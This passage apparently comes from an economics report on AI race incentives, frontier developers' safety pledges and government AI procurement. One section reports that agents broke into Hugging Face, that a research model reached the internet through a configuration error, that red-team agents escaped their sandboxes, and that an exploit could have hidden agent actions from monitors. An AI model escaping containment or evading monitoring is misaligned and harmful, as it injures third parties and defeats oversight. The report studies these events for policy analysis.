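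- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has sharply accelerated AI progress. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases too. It now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves Anthropic to decide when such a case arises.

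Making delay depend on a lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. But the old promise was also less firm than it looked, because, as Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version went further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

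Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals are strict or far behind. The two rules would give similar results if every developer could see what the others were doing. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases the looser safeguards now apply by default.

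Williams and Freund criticised the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. But they note that an actual pause would have warned the public far more strongly than a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, may weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

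The change is good evidence that competition affects what a developer will promise. It is weaker evidence that competition affects what a developer does, since Anthropic kept its existing protections and said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Blaming rivals is also a convenient excuse for dropping a burdensome commitment. One test of a company's sincerity is how hard it works for a rule that binds all developers, since that would remove the problem it complains about. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to promote regulation than it should, given its own argument.

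### Pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice within two months. The first pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

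In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some used previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found.

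Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer, and OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests raised safety concerns. Shelving a release probably hurts a developer more than a short training pause, because rivals can win customers in the meantime.

The public record suggests that incidents were the main cause of OpenAI's two pauses, though company policy also played a part in August. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It therefore applied its strictest controls to work on Astra, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that some of this work had to wait for more secure systems.

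It is harder to judge how much outside pressure contributed to the September pause. The pause began more than a week before companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, so the accord cannot explain it. But OpenAI's agents had harmed another company, and fear of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers may also have influenced OpenAI. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

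Help Net Security reports substantial engineering work and "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, in which automated systems check what its models do and alert staff to suspicious activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

These pauses show that a frontier developer will accept some delay without a rival's agreement. They are consistent with the race models, which predict some delay, but too little. In Gan's baseline, a racing developer accepts a month of delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent. By the same arithmetic, an 11-day delay requires a cut of only about 3 percent, which closing a hole through which models have already escaped could plausibly achieve. The pauses are also consistent with Anthropic's argument, which concerns stopping for as long as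 it takes to make a model safe. A developer can lose two weeks and keep most of its position, but it might lose the race during an open-ended pause.

OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems only after its agents had broken out. Competition may have led it to spend too little on containment, or it may have underestimated its models. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, also found an exploit in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

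### When customers pay for safety

Race models mostly treat safety as something that slows a developer down, but customers may also pay more for a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine. In the paper's main model, the supplier bears none of these losses directly.

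The supplier still has a reason to do safety training. It chooses how much to do before it bargains with each agency over a fee, and an agency will pay more for access if the model saves it more money. The agencies can then add safety training of their own, using data that better suits their business.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/S<sup>β</sup>. Here S is the total amount of safety training, b is how expensive failures are, β is how quickly training reduces them, and a is the cost that no amount of training removes. If the supplier has not already done enough, each agency adds training until the total reaches:

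**S = (βbA/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>**

A is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of training. If β is 1, making failures four times as expensive doubles the amount of safety training.

Competition among the agencies affects their safety spending through A. An agency with fewer failures has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It doesn't bear its rivals' losses, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. With five agencies and a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical ones), a cut in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. If β is 1, each agency wants about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profits.

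Adding competitors does not always make products safer. With more rivals, each agency sells less and gains less from preventing failures. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five cuts how much safety training each one wants by about 17 percent. But the supplier has more reason to do safety training itself, because each extra customer gives it another fee to raise. With enough customers, the supplier may do so much that the agencies do none.

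The supplier may nevertheless do too little safety work. Suppose some of this work would save each of ten agencies $100,000 in training of their own, and the supplier can capture half of that saving through a higher subscription fee. If the work costs $700,000, the supplier will refuse to do it because it would gain only $500,000, even though the agencies would save $1 million in total. The agencies would be better off paying for the work jointly, but each negotiates alone.

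Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees to cover it and spends the same amount on safety. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the failures. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, which can reduce safety spending.

Frontier AI has several suppliers. Tsoy argues that competition among them would lower fees without changing the level of safety, provided that customers find it costly to switch. If they could switch freely, suppliers would compete on price until none earned anything from its customers. Access to a freely available model does not change the level of safety either, as long as the agencies stay with the supplier. An agency that switched to such a model would generally have less safety training in total, because it would no longer benefit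 from the supplier's.

### Harm outside the contract

Tsoy's argument works for failures that cost the customer money. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice, because it loses business when the advice is bad. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a model from attacking another company during training. The harm to Hugging Face in July did not come from a faulty product it had bought from OpenAI, so a better chatbot contract would not have protected it.

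Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and, in the main measure of welfare, direct harm to consumers. Developers may therefore spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit and still spend too little for society. Adding harm to consumers in an extension does not always justify more safety, because safer models also attract more use, which can increase the number of accidents that training cannot prevent.

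The gap is widest for a disaster that could harm almost everyone. Each customer would suffer only a tiny part of the loss, so customers have little reason to pay more for protection against it, and the developer has little to gain from offering that protection. Fines could make the companies involved pay for some of the harm to outsiders. But a court can impose them only if it can trace the harm to a company and that company survives to pay, and neither is likely after a large enough catastrophe.

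## How much of the demand for AI comes from governments

Unlike the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, a government has reasons to care about harm to people outside the contract. But if it buys very little, a developer can ignore what it wants. The most detailed public figures are American, and the contracts they cover are worth well under 1 percent of a leading developer's sales.

### The Pentagon's $200 million agreements

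In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for office work and military operations. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that the total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option in all four agreements.

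A ceiling is the most that an agency may spend under an agreement, an obligation is money it has legally committed, and an outlay is money it has paid. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon initially obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI, or 1 percent of the ceiling. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record, lists the same total obligated on 31 March 2026, more than nine months later. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar.

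Anthropic's agreement also began with just under $2 million, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, though that entry dates from August 2025 and would not include later payments. OpenAI got more committed money from a little-noticed contract with US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, which agreed in October 2025 to pay it $3.5 million for training on an AI platform. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists the whole sum as obligated.

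These records may be incomplete. All three contracts are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the government does not have to disclose them on USASpending.gov, its public spending database. Agencies also buy models through cloud companies and resellers, so some of the money that reaches a developer may appear under another company's name.

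### A fraction of 1 percent

AI developers usually report their sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Reuters reported on 17 August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, equivalent to about $5.4 billion a month. Press reports put OpenAI's run rate at more than $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September. Either OpenAI grew extraordinarily fast in those seven weeks or the reports counted revenue differently. No auditor has published a check of these figures, and a run rate can overstate annual revenue if it is based on unusually good months.

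The comparison with government contracts hardly depends on which figure is right:

- If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be 0.3 percent of a $65 billion run rate.
- Spread over the two years that Anthropic gives as the length of its agreement, it would be 0.15 percent.
- The $2 million on record as obligated is 0.003 percent.

The Pentagon's $200 million ceiling was a larger share of OpenAI's revenue when the Pentagon set it than it is now. In June 2025, OpenAI's annual run rate was about $10 billion, so the ceiling equaled 2 percent. Private demand has since grown so fast that a government would have to spend several times as much to remain an equally important customer.

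Total federal purchases from a developer are surely larger than one agreement. But to provide a tenth of a $65 billion run rate, the government would have to spend $6.5 billion a year with that developer, more than 30 times the Pentagon ceiling. If spending is anywhere near the recorded level, purchases alone can have added little to the reward for winning the race, which weakens the part of AI Now's argument about purchases.

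### ChatGPT for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, sought low prices. Its OneGov programme treats the whole federal government as a single buyer, according to Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025). In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for $1. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a similar $1 deal for Anthropic's Claude that also covered Congress and the courts. xAI then offered Grok at 42 cents per agency.

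These prices were introductory offers. In September 2026, GSA replaced OpenAI's offer with a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal price, with no minimum. GSA said the first deals let agencies try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process. GSA's price list, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI), was updated on 25 November 2026. It listed Claude at a 40 percent discount on usage until January 2029, while Google's Gemini, at 47 cents per agency, and Grok still had nominal prices that expire in early 2027.

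GSA says its AI agreements have made these tools available to about 3.5 million federal employees and saved $1.4 billion. The saving is an estimate of discounts, so it doesn't measure government spending or developer revenue. OpenAI waives its licence fee for governments, which is normally $15 per user a month according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). If all 3.5 million employees had a licence at that price, OpenAI would receive $630 million a year, or 0.9 percent of a $70 billion run rate. Even at full price, the federal workforce is therefore a modest market for office software. Usage charges would be extra, and employees who run agents all day could cost the government far more.

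### The $46 billion request

The Pentagon's plans for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, are on another scale. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes these requests:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones, and defence against them | $53.6 billion |
| "Sovereign" AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
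| AI projects in areas such as cyber operations and maintenance | $0.5 billion |

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports a $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops military drones and the software that coordinates them. This appears to be the $53.6 billion in the table plus $1 billion from the ordinary budget, so adding it to the table's figure would count most of the money twice. The group received $225.9 million in 2026.

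Little of the $46 billion would go to frontier developers for their models. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with a joint system that the government largely owns. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the secure data centres and chips would cost $29.5 billion in 2027, which is probably part of the $46 billion. Most of that money would go to chipmakers and builders. The plan also includes a "strategic training core", which could make the Pentagon less dependent on developers' own computers.

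The two smaller AI lines seem more likely to pay for models. If OpenAI and Anthropic received all $2.9 billion, that would be about 2 percent of their combined run rate of $135 billion.

Congress also has to provide the money, and it has resisted. Everything in the table is part of a $350 billion request for "mandatory" funding, which Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated". The House later approved a blueprint with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. If Congress cut every item in proportion, AI infrastructure would get about $8 billion.

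MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a Senate bill that would instead move part of the request into the regular annual budget, including $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The article does not list AI infrastructure among the items moved. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress looks unlikely to pass the full $350 billion that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still wants.

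### China, Britain and the European Union

Figures for other governments are older or measure something else. For China, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used public military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. That was before ChatGPT, and much of the money went on things like autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis, so the estimate doesn't show how much Chinese frontier developers now earn from the state.

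In its 2025 spending review, the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan, to be spent over several years on computing capacity, research and public services. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories the same year. Both resemble the Pentagon's infrastructure request more than its contracts with developers. None of these figures includes a separate amount for frontier models, so nobody can use them to repeat the American calculation.

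### Influence beyond revenue

A customer that provides 0.3 percent of sales would normally have little influence over a product. The US government has more, partly because other people watch how it treats a company. In March 2026, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* argued that Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon endangered the more than $60 billion that investors had put into the company, which is 300 times the ceiling of its agreement. That was a journalist's judgment, and Anthropic's reported run rate five months later suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. But a board that had just raised $30 billion in a month would worry about such a headline whether or not it proved true.

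The government can also affect sales between private companies. A supply chain risk designation is a US legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. It may lead the agency's contractors to drop that supplier from their government work. An aircraft manufacturer that doesn't want to run two sets of software might then drop the supplier everywhere. The contractors' combined spending on AI could easily exceed the Pentagon's.

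Security approvals also tie developers to the government. A cloud service must have authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security review, or be in the process of getting it. GSA encourages agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have granted, so the first approval makes later sales easier. Secure facilities and staff with clearances are expensive, and a developer recovers little of what it spent on them if it leaves the government market. But these costs keep out competitors, which weakens the government's bargaining position.

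Developers also sell to governments in the hope of later contracts, which is why one would sell software to a government department for 42 cents. Employees get used to the product and build their work around it, and the developer expects to charge properly afterwards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. OpenAI and xAI also set up special government businesses when they announced their Pentagon agreements. A developer hoping for larger contracts may accept conditions that current revenue would not justify. But the government has this influence only while the developer believes those contracts are coming, and the influence weakens if Congress refuses the money.

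### When the government was the only customer

Governments have dominated the demand for a new technology before. In the early 1960s, the military and the space programme were almost the only buyers of integrated circuits (chips that hold many electronic components) in the United States, for projects such as the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. The economist John Tilton published yearly figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column multiplies his totals by his shares.

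| Year | US production | Average price per chip | Share for military and space use | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% | $15 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% | $57 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% | $98 million |
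| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

The government's share of chip purchases fell below half within five years, even though it never cut its purchases, which grew nearly thirtyfold over the period. Its early orders gave manufacturers a reason to produce chips in quantity while chips were still too expensive for most businesses. As prices fell, commercial buyers began to buy more chips than the government did.

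Consumers and businesses bought AI before the US government did, the reverse of what happened with chips. The Pentagon spent almost 18 months studying generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. In 1962 it paid $50 for a chip because missile designers would pay a great deal to save weight, but in 2025 federal agencies paid less for ChatGPT than private subscribers did. A buyer that arrives early and pays more than anyone else can largely decide what gets built. The US government is not in that position with general-purpose models, though it may be with military drones.

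### How governments could become the main customers

If a developer's private customers already spend $65 billion a year with it, governments would have to spend more than that to provide over half of its revenue. This would exceed the Pentagon's entire request for AI infrastructure.

A long war between major powers could produce demand on that scale. The US military used Anthropic's models in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios, but those smaller operations evidently did not produce that much demand. Still, the request for autonomous warfare rose about 240-fold in one year, which shows how quickly military plans can change. A government at war might also order developers to serve it before their private customers. Its share would then rise even faster than its spending, because developers could not sell the computing power used for the war to anyone else.

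Even without a war, governments could also become the main customers for a developer's newest models. If a model is too dangerous to sell openly, it may be available only to a few agencies and carefully chosen companies. OpenAI's September agreement already combines its discounts with expanded access for public-sector cyber defenders. The developer would still earn most of its money from older models. But the race is to build the newest model, so a government that was almost the only customer for that model could strongly influence the race while providing a small part of the developer's total revenue.

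A collapse in private demand would also raise the government's share, but that share would still be small. If a developer's private sales fell by 90 percent, from $65 billion to $6.5 billion, a $200 million contract would provide only 3 percent of its revenue. The developer would need a rescue, and a government that paid for one would probably lend it money or buy part of the company, because buying more chatbots would replace very little of the lost revenue.

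## How the way contracts are awarded changes the race

A government that wants a frontier model can give one contract to the first or most capable developer, divide the same money equally among several developers, or pay every developer whose model passes a fixed safety test. A town with $3,000 to spend on a footrace has similar options: $3,000 to the winner, $1,000 to each of three runners who finish, or $1,000 to each finisher who has passed a medical check. A runner with a sore knee has a reason to speed up only if the money goes to the winner.

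### One contract in Gan's model

Gan's formula for the racing hurdle gives an idea of how much this choice could matter. Gan did not apply it to government contracts, so the contract figures below are new calculations.

In the baseline, three developers each have a business worth B and the prize is worth 3B, so the prize share π is 0.50 and the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Suppose a government adds a contract worth B, payable at the end of the race.

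- If only the winner gets it, the prize grows to 4B out of a total of 7B. This raises π to 0.57 and the hurdle to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.57 = 9.3%.
- If the three developers share it equally, each business is worth 1.33B and the prize is still 3B, again out of 7B. This lowers π to 0.43 and the hurdle to 7.2%.
- If every developer that passes a test gets a third of it, and all three expect to pass, the hurdle is also 7.2%.

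The equal split slows the race because it makes each developer's business worth more, so each is less willing to risk losing it in a catastrophe for a better chance at the same prize.

The table shows roughly what these hurdles mean for speed and danger. The ranges come from the nearest cases that Gan reports.

| Case | π | Racing hurdle | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
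| No contract | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contract for the winner alone | 0.57 | 9.3% | 75–95% | 79–81% |
| Contract shared equally | 0.43 | 7.2% | 25–50% | 66–75% |
| No contract, contest half as decisive | 0.50 | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |

If the winner got half the contract and all three developers shared the other half, the hurdle would stay at 8.3 percent. The prize is already half the total value in this example, so a contract speeds up the race only if more than half of it goes to the winner.

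These effects are large only because the contract is large, and no known government contract for AI models is worth nearly as much as a developer's whole business. If the contract were worth a hundredth of B, giving it to the winner would raise the hurdle by about 0.01 percentage points.

In the last row of the table, Gan halves the contest sensitivity, so arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning the prize by half as much. The research share falls to 8 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 29.4 months instead of 18. To get the same result with equal payments, a government would have to add 6B, which is the value of the entire industry in the baseline, including the prize.

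Making it easier for customers to switch suppliers would be a cheaper way to weaken the incentive to race, since a developer that arrives first gains less if its customers can leave for a later model. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Biden-era policy paper, Eyre proposes that agencies buy cloud services from more than one company and ban fees for moving data to a competitor. Eyre's aim is to protect competition, not to make AI safer. Federal agencies buy too little to change the whole market by themselves, though Eyre argues that terms every bidder must accept can become standard across an industry.

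A drawback of equal payments is that they can lead rivals to speed up when one developer slows down a little on its own. In Gan's model with three developers, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times as much as each developer's business, and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline ratio is exactly three. The equal split lowers it to 2.25, so the other two would speed up, while the winner-only contract raises it to 4, so they would slow down too.

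The model also counts only what developers have at the end of the race, so it cannot show what happens if a government pays early. A developer could spend an advance on chips and go faster, even if all its rivals received the same amount.

### Paying for a passed test

An award for passing a test slows the race only if it doesn't matter who passes first. If the first developer to pass takes all the money, the award still rewards speed. A single deadline can have a similar effect, because a developer that is running late may rush its work to qualify. A government can reduce this pressure by letting developers qualify at any time and reserving money for those that qualify later.

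Unlike an unconditional payment, the test also gives developers a reason to spend more on safety. If every developer in Gan's model had to double its safety research to 10 percent of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. If they had to raise it to 25 percent, the probability would fall to 53.6 percent. The gains would be larger if developers didn't respond by racing harder. Better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous for them, so they raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent in the first case and to 75 percent in the second.

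A contract can produce such gains only if the developers would otherwise have failed the test and think the contract is worth the extra work. If they would all have passed anyway, the contract's only effect comes from paying them equally.

### Why buyers hold tournaments

A buyer may hold a contest because it can't describe what it wants precisely enough to write a test. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) points out that a sponsor often can't observe how much researchers put into a project, and that a court can't verify how good the result is. A contract that pays for effort or quality is therefore hard to enforce. In a research tournament, the sponsor instead promises a fixed prize for the best result. For example, a restaurant can't define in a contract how good a new dish should taste, but it can promise $5,000 to the cook who makes the best one.

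A government can promise a safety award to every developer that passes only if it can define what counts as passing. Otherwise it may have to rank the models, which makes the award a contest, though it could rank them by safety instead of capability.

Taylor finds that a sponsor should not let everyone enter, because each contestant does less research as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, consider contestants with different research costs, who pay to enter. Each contestant's chance of winning is its share of all the research done. If m contestants have the same cost c per unit of research and compete for a prize P, each of them does this much:

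**P(m − 1)/(m²c)**

With a prize of $100 million and a cost of $1 million per unit, two contestants do 25 units each and five do 16 each. The total rises from 50 units to 80, so more contestants seem to give the buyer more for its money. But the buyer could also use a different prize for each number of contestants and charge them for entry. Suppose it wants 100 units in total, and each contestant must first spend $5 million on a laboratory:

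| | Two contestants | Five contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Prize needed for 100 units | $200 million | $125 million |
| Research by each contestant | 50 units | 20 units |
| Expected profit of each, before any entry fee | $45 million | $0 |
| Most that the buyer can charge in entry fees | $90 million | $0 |
| Buyer's cost after fees | $110 million | $125 million |

The buyer gets the same amount of research from two contestants as from five, but with five it also has to cover the cost of three more laboratories. In a technical appendix, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) prove that two contestants are the cheapest way to obtain a fixed total of research. The proof requires that the ratio of the contestants' highest research cost to their average does not fall as more of them join. The result also depends on entry fees. A buyer that couldn't charge them would pay $200 million with two contestants and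 $125 million with five, so it would prefer five.

### Whether the cheapest contest is safe

In these tournament models, the buyer wants research at the lowest cost, and the research harms nobody. A government that used these models to decide how to buy frontier AI would ignore the risk to others, just as the developers do. The number of contestants best for the buyer could be safe only by coincidence.

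Gan's model also supports having few developers, but for a different reason. Tournament contestants pay for all of their own research, so each does less of it when a new rival lowers its chance of winning. Racing developers bear only part of the hazard they create. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month earlier is worth between 2.5 and 2.75 percent to a developer whether there are two developers or five, but the share of the hazard each one takes into account falls from a half to a fifth.

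A winner-only contract could therefore make the race safer if it led one developer to drop out. Suppose one of the three drops out when the government announces such a contract, worth B. The remaining two then have a hurdle of 5.5 percent by Gan's formula, compared with 7.2 percent for three developers sharing the contract. If each developer instead adds its own hazard to the total, the hurdle for the two is 8.3 percent, but there is one fewer source of danger. The probability of catastrophe is then about 60 percent, compared with 66 to 75 percent for three developers sharing.

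That is a weak argument for single awards. A developer that earns nearly all its money from private customers has little reason to leave the race if it loses a government contract. In Polborn's earlier model, most of the danger comes from having any competitor at all, so two developers might be no safer than three. The calculation does show a drawback of spreading contracts to preserve competition, as Eyre recommends. If the money keeps a developer in the race that would otherwise have left, the added danger could outweigh the benefit of the equal split.

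Dividing a contract may not slow developers if their shares depend on rank, because a developer that knows it can't come first can still work hard for second place. Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, paid people to solve mazes. Participants solved the fewest when their pay did not depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. The pattern was strongest when participants knew how everyone had done in an earlier round.

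In the theoretical model in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018), a single prize produces the most total effort when luck rarely makes a huge difference, but sharing the prize works better when luck sometimes does, as in the sale of creative products. AI research may be like that if one discovery can put a developer far ahead. Contracts of $300 million, $200 million and $100 million for the three best models might then speed up the race more than one contract of $600 million, while three equal contracts of $200 million would not reward speed.

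### Competitions for American defence contracts

The American military build-up of the early 1980s provides evidence of how contests for contracts affect private research. In *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, Lichtenberg (1986) studied "design and technical competitions", in which companies submit detailed proposals and the highest-scoring proposal generally wins. A typical proposal was 23,000 to 38,000 pages long. Lockheed said it had spent low hundreds of millions of dollars on research for a new fighter aircraft before submitting its proposal.

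Lichtenberg argues that the government uses these competitions because it doesn't know which company is most capable. Companies show their ability by doing research at their own expense, much as students pay for degrees partly to impress employers.

To measure the effect, he followed 187 companies from 1979 to 1984 and compared changes in each company's research spending with changes in its sales to the federal government and to other customers. But research can also help a company win contracts, which would distort the comparison. He therefore made a second set of estimates, predicting each company's federal sales from total federal spending on the kinds of products it sold.

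| Extra dollar of sales | Extra private research, simple comparison | Extra private research, second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| To non-government customers | 2.3 cents | 2.3 cents |
| To the government, all contracts | 5.2 cents | 9.8 cents |
| Competitive contracts | 14.8 cents | 41.7 cents |
| Non-competitive contracts | 3.7 cents | 4.7 cents (not significant) |

The contrast is sharper for research contracts. In the simple comparison, each dollar of competitive research contracts was associated with 48 cents more private research spending, while each dollar of non-competitive ones was associated with 20 cents less. A company that the government pays directly may stop spending its own money on the same work. The second estimates for these two groups have the same signs but are too imprecise to confirm the result.

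Lichtenberg estimated that sales to the government accounted for 20 percent of these companies' sales-related private research in 1979 and 29 percent in 1984. In 1983, the Pentagon and NASA reimbursed major contractors for $1.6 billion of the $3.9 billion they had spent on research outside specific contracts. Lichtenberg later calculated that the Pentagon's long-run subsidy was much larger than the tax credit for research that Congress had enacted in 1981.

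*Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025) describes a 1983 study by Levy and Terleckyj, which found that each dollar of federal research contracted to industry stimulated 27 cents of private research. Lichtenberg, by contrast, found no significant effect for research contracts as a whole, apparently because the competitive and non-competitive ones offset each other. *Innovation for hire* (2020) also links federal purchases to more research by contractors, but finds that they do research just as intensively for private customers. That casts doubt on the fourfold difference in Lichtenberg's second estimate, at least for more recent contracts.

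Even if the fourfold difference held for AI, current contracts would have little effect. A government that provided 0.3 percent of a developer's sales would account for about 1.3 percent of the research those sales support. More private research would not necessarily reduce safety, since a competition that scored proposals on safety could draw private money into safety research.

Much of the reward in defence competitions came from follow-on contracts. In 1984, the Pentagon awarded $11.6 billion directly through design and technical competitions, and another $31.6 billion in follow-on contracts to companies that had won earlier competitions. If the developers with the Pentagon's four AI agreements of 2025 expect the best model to win much larger orders afterwards, they are still competing for a prize, even though the agreements look like an equal split.

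### Police contracts in China

A contract can also give its winner data, which can be more useful than the money. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. These companies need huge amounts of video to train their systems, and Chinese police agencies have it. A company that works for the police can use their video to improve its software, then sell shops and other private customers products that use the same technology.

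Beraja and colleagues matched nearly all the companies in this industry with their government contracts and with the official register of new software. They compared companies that won police contracts in areas with many high-resolution cameras to companies that won them in areas with few. Because both groups had police contracts, the comparison separates the effect of the data from the general benefits of working for the police, such as income and reputation.

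The companies with access to more video released about two more commercial products over the next three years than the others. They also produced more software for the government, so the commercial products did not displace the police work. Before the contracts, the two groups had shown no difference in their rate of new releases. The study measures the effect of having more data, not the effect of winning a police contract, and it counts products without measuring their quality.

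A single contract of this kind is worth more than its price because it gives the winner a head start in the private market. Giving several developers the same access would avoid that. Eyre recommends that agencies forbid contractors from using government data for anything except the product they were hired to make, and publish data from such products where appropriate. A ban on reusing data may not be enough, however, because a company may still be able to reuse the algorithms it trained on the data, as Beraja and colleagues note.

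Police video would probably be of little use to a developer of language models, which learn mostly from text. Records of how officials and soldiers use AI agents could be more valuable, because private rivals have no equivalent. If only one developer could train on those records, its contract might affect who wins the race even if the government paid just a dollar.

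## Safety conditions in government contracts

A government that buys a small share of a company's output can still change the product that other customers get. It writes a requirement into its contracts, and the supplier has to prove that its product complies. If making one product for all customers is cheaper than making two, private customers get the compliant product too.

A supplier has reason to extend one buyer's safety requirement to all its customers if that costs less than making two versions. Suppose a furniture maker sells 10,000 chairs a year, 500 of them to schools that require a flame-resistant fabric costing $2 more per chair. Using the fabric on the other 9,500 chairs would cost $19,000. If a second production line would cost $30,000, every customer gets the safer chair, but if it would cost $10,000, only the schools do.

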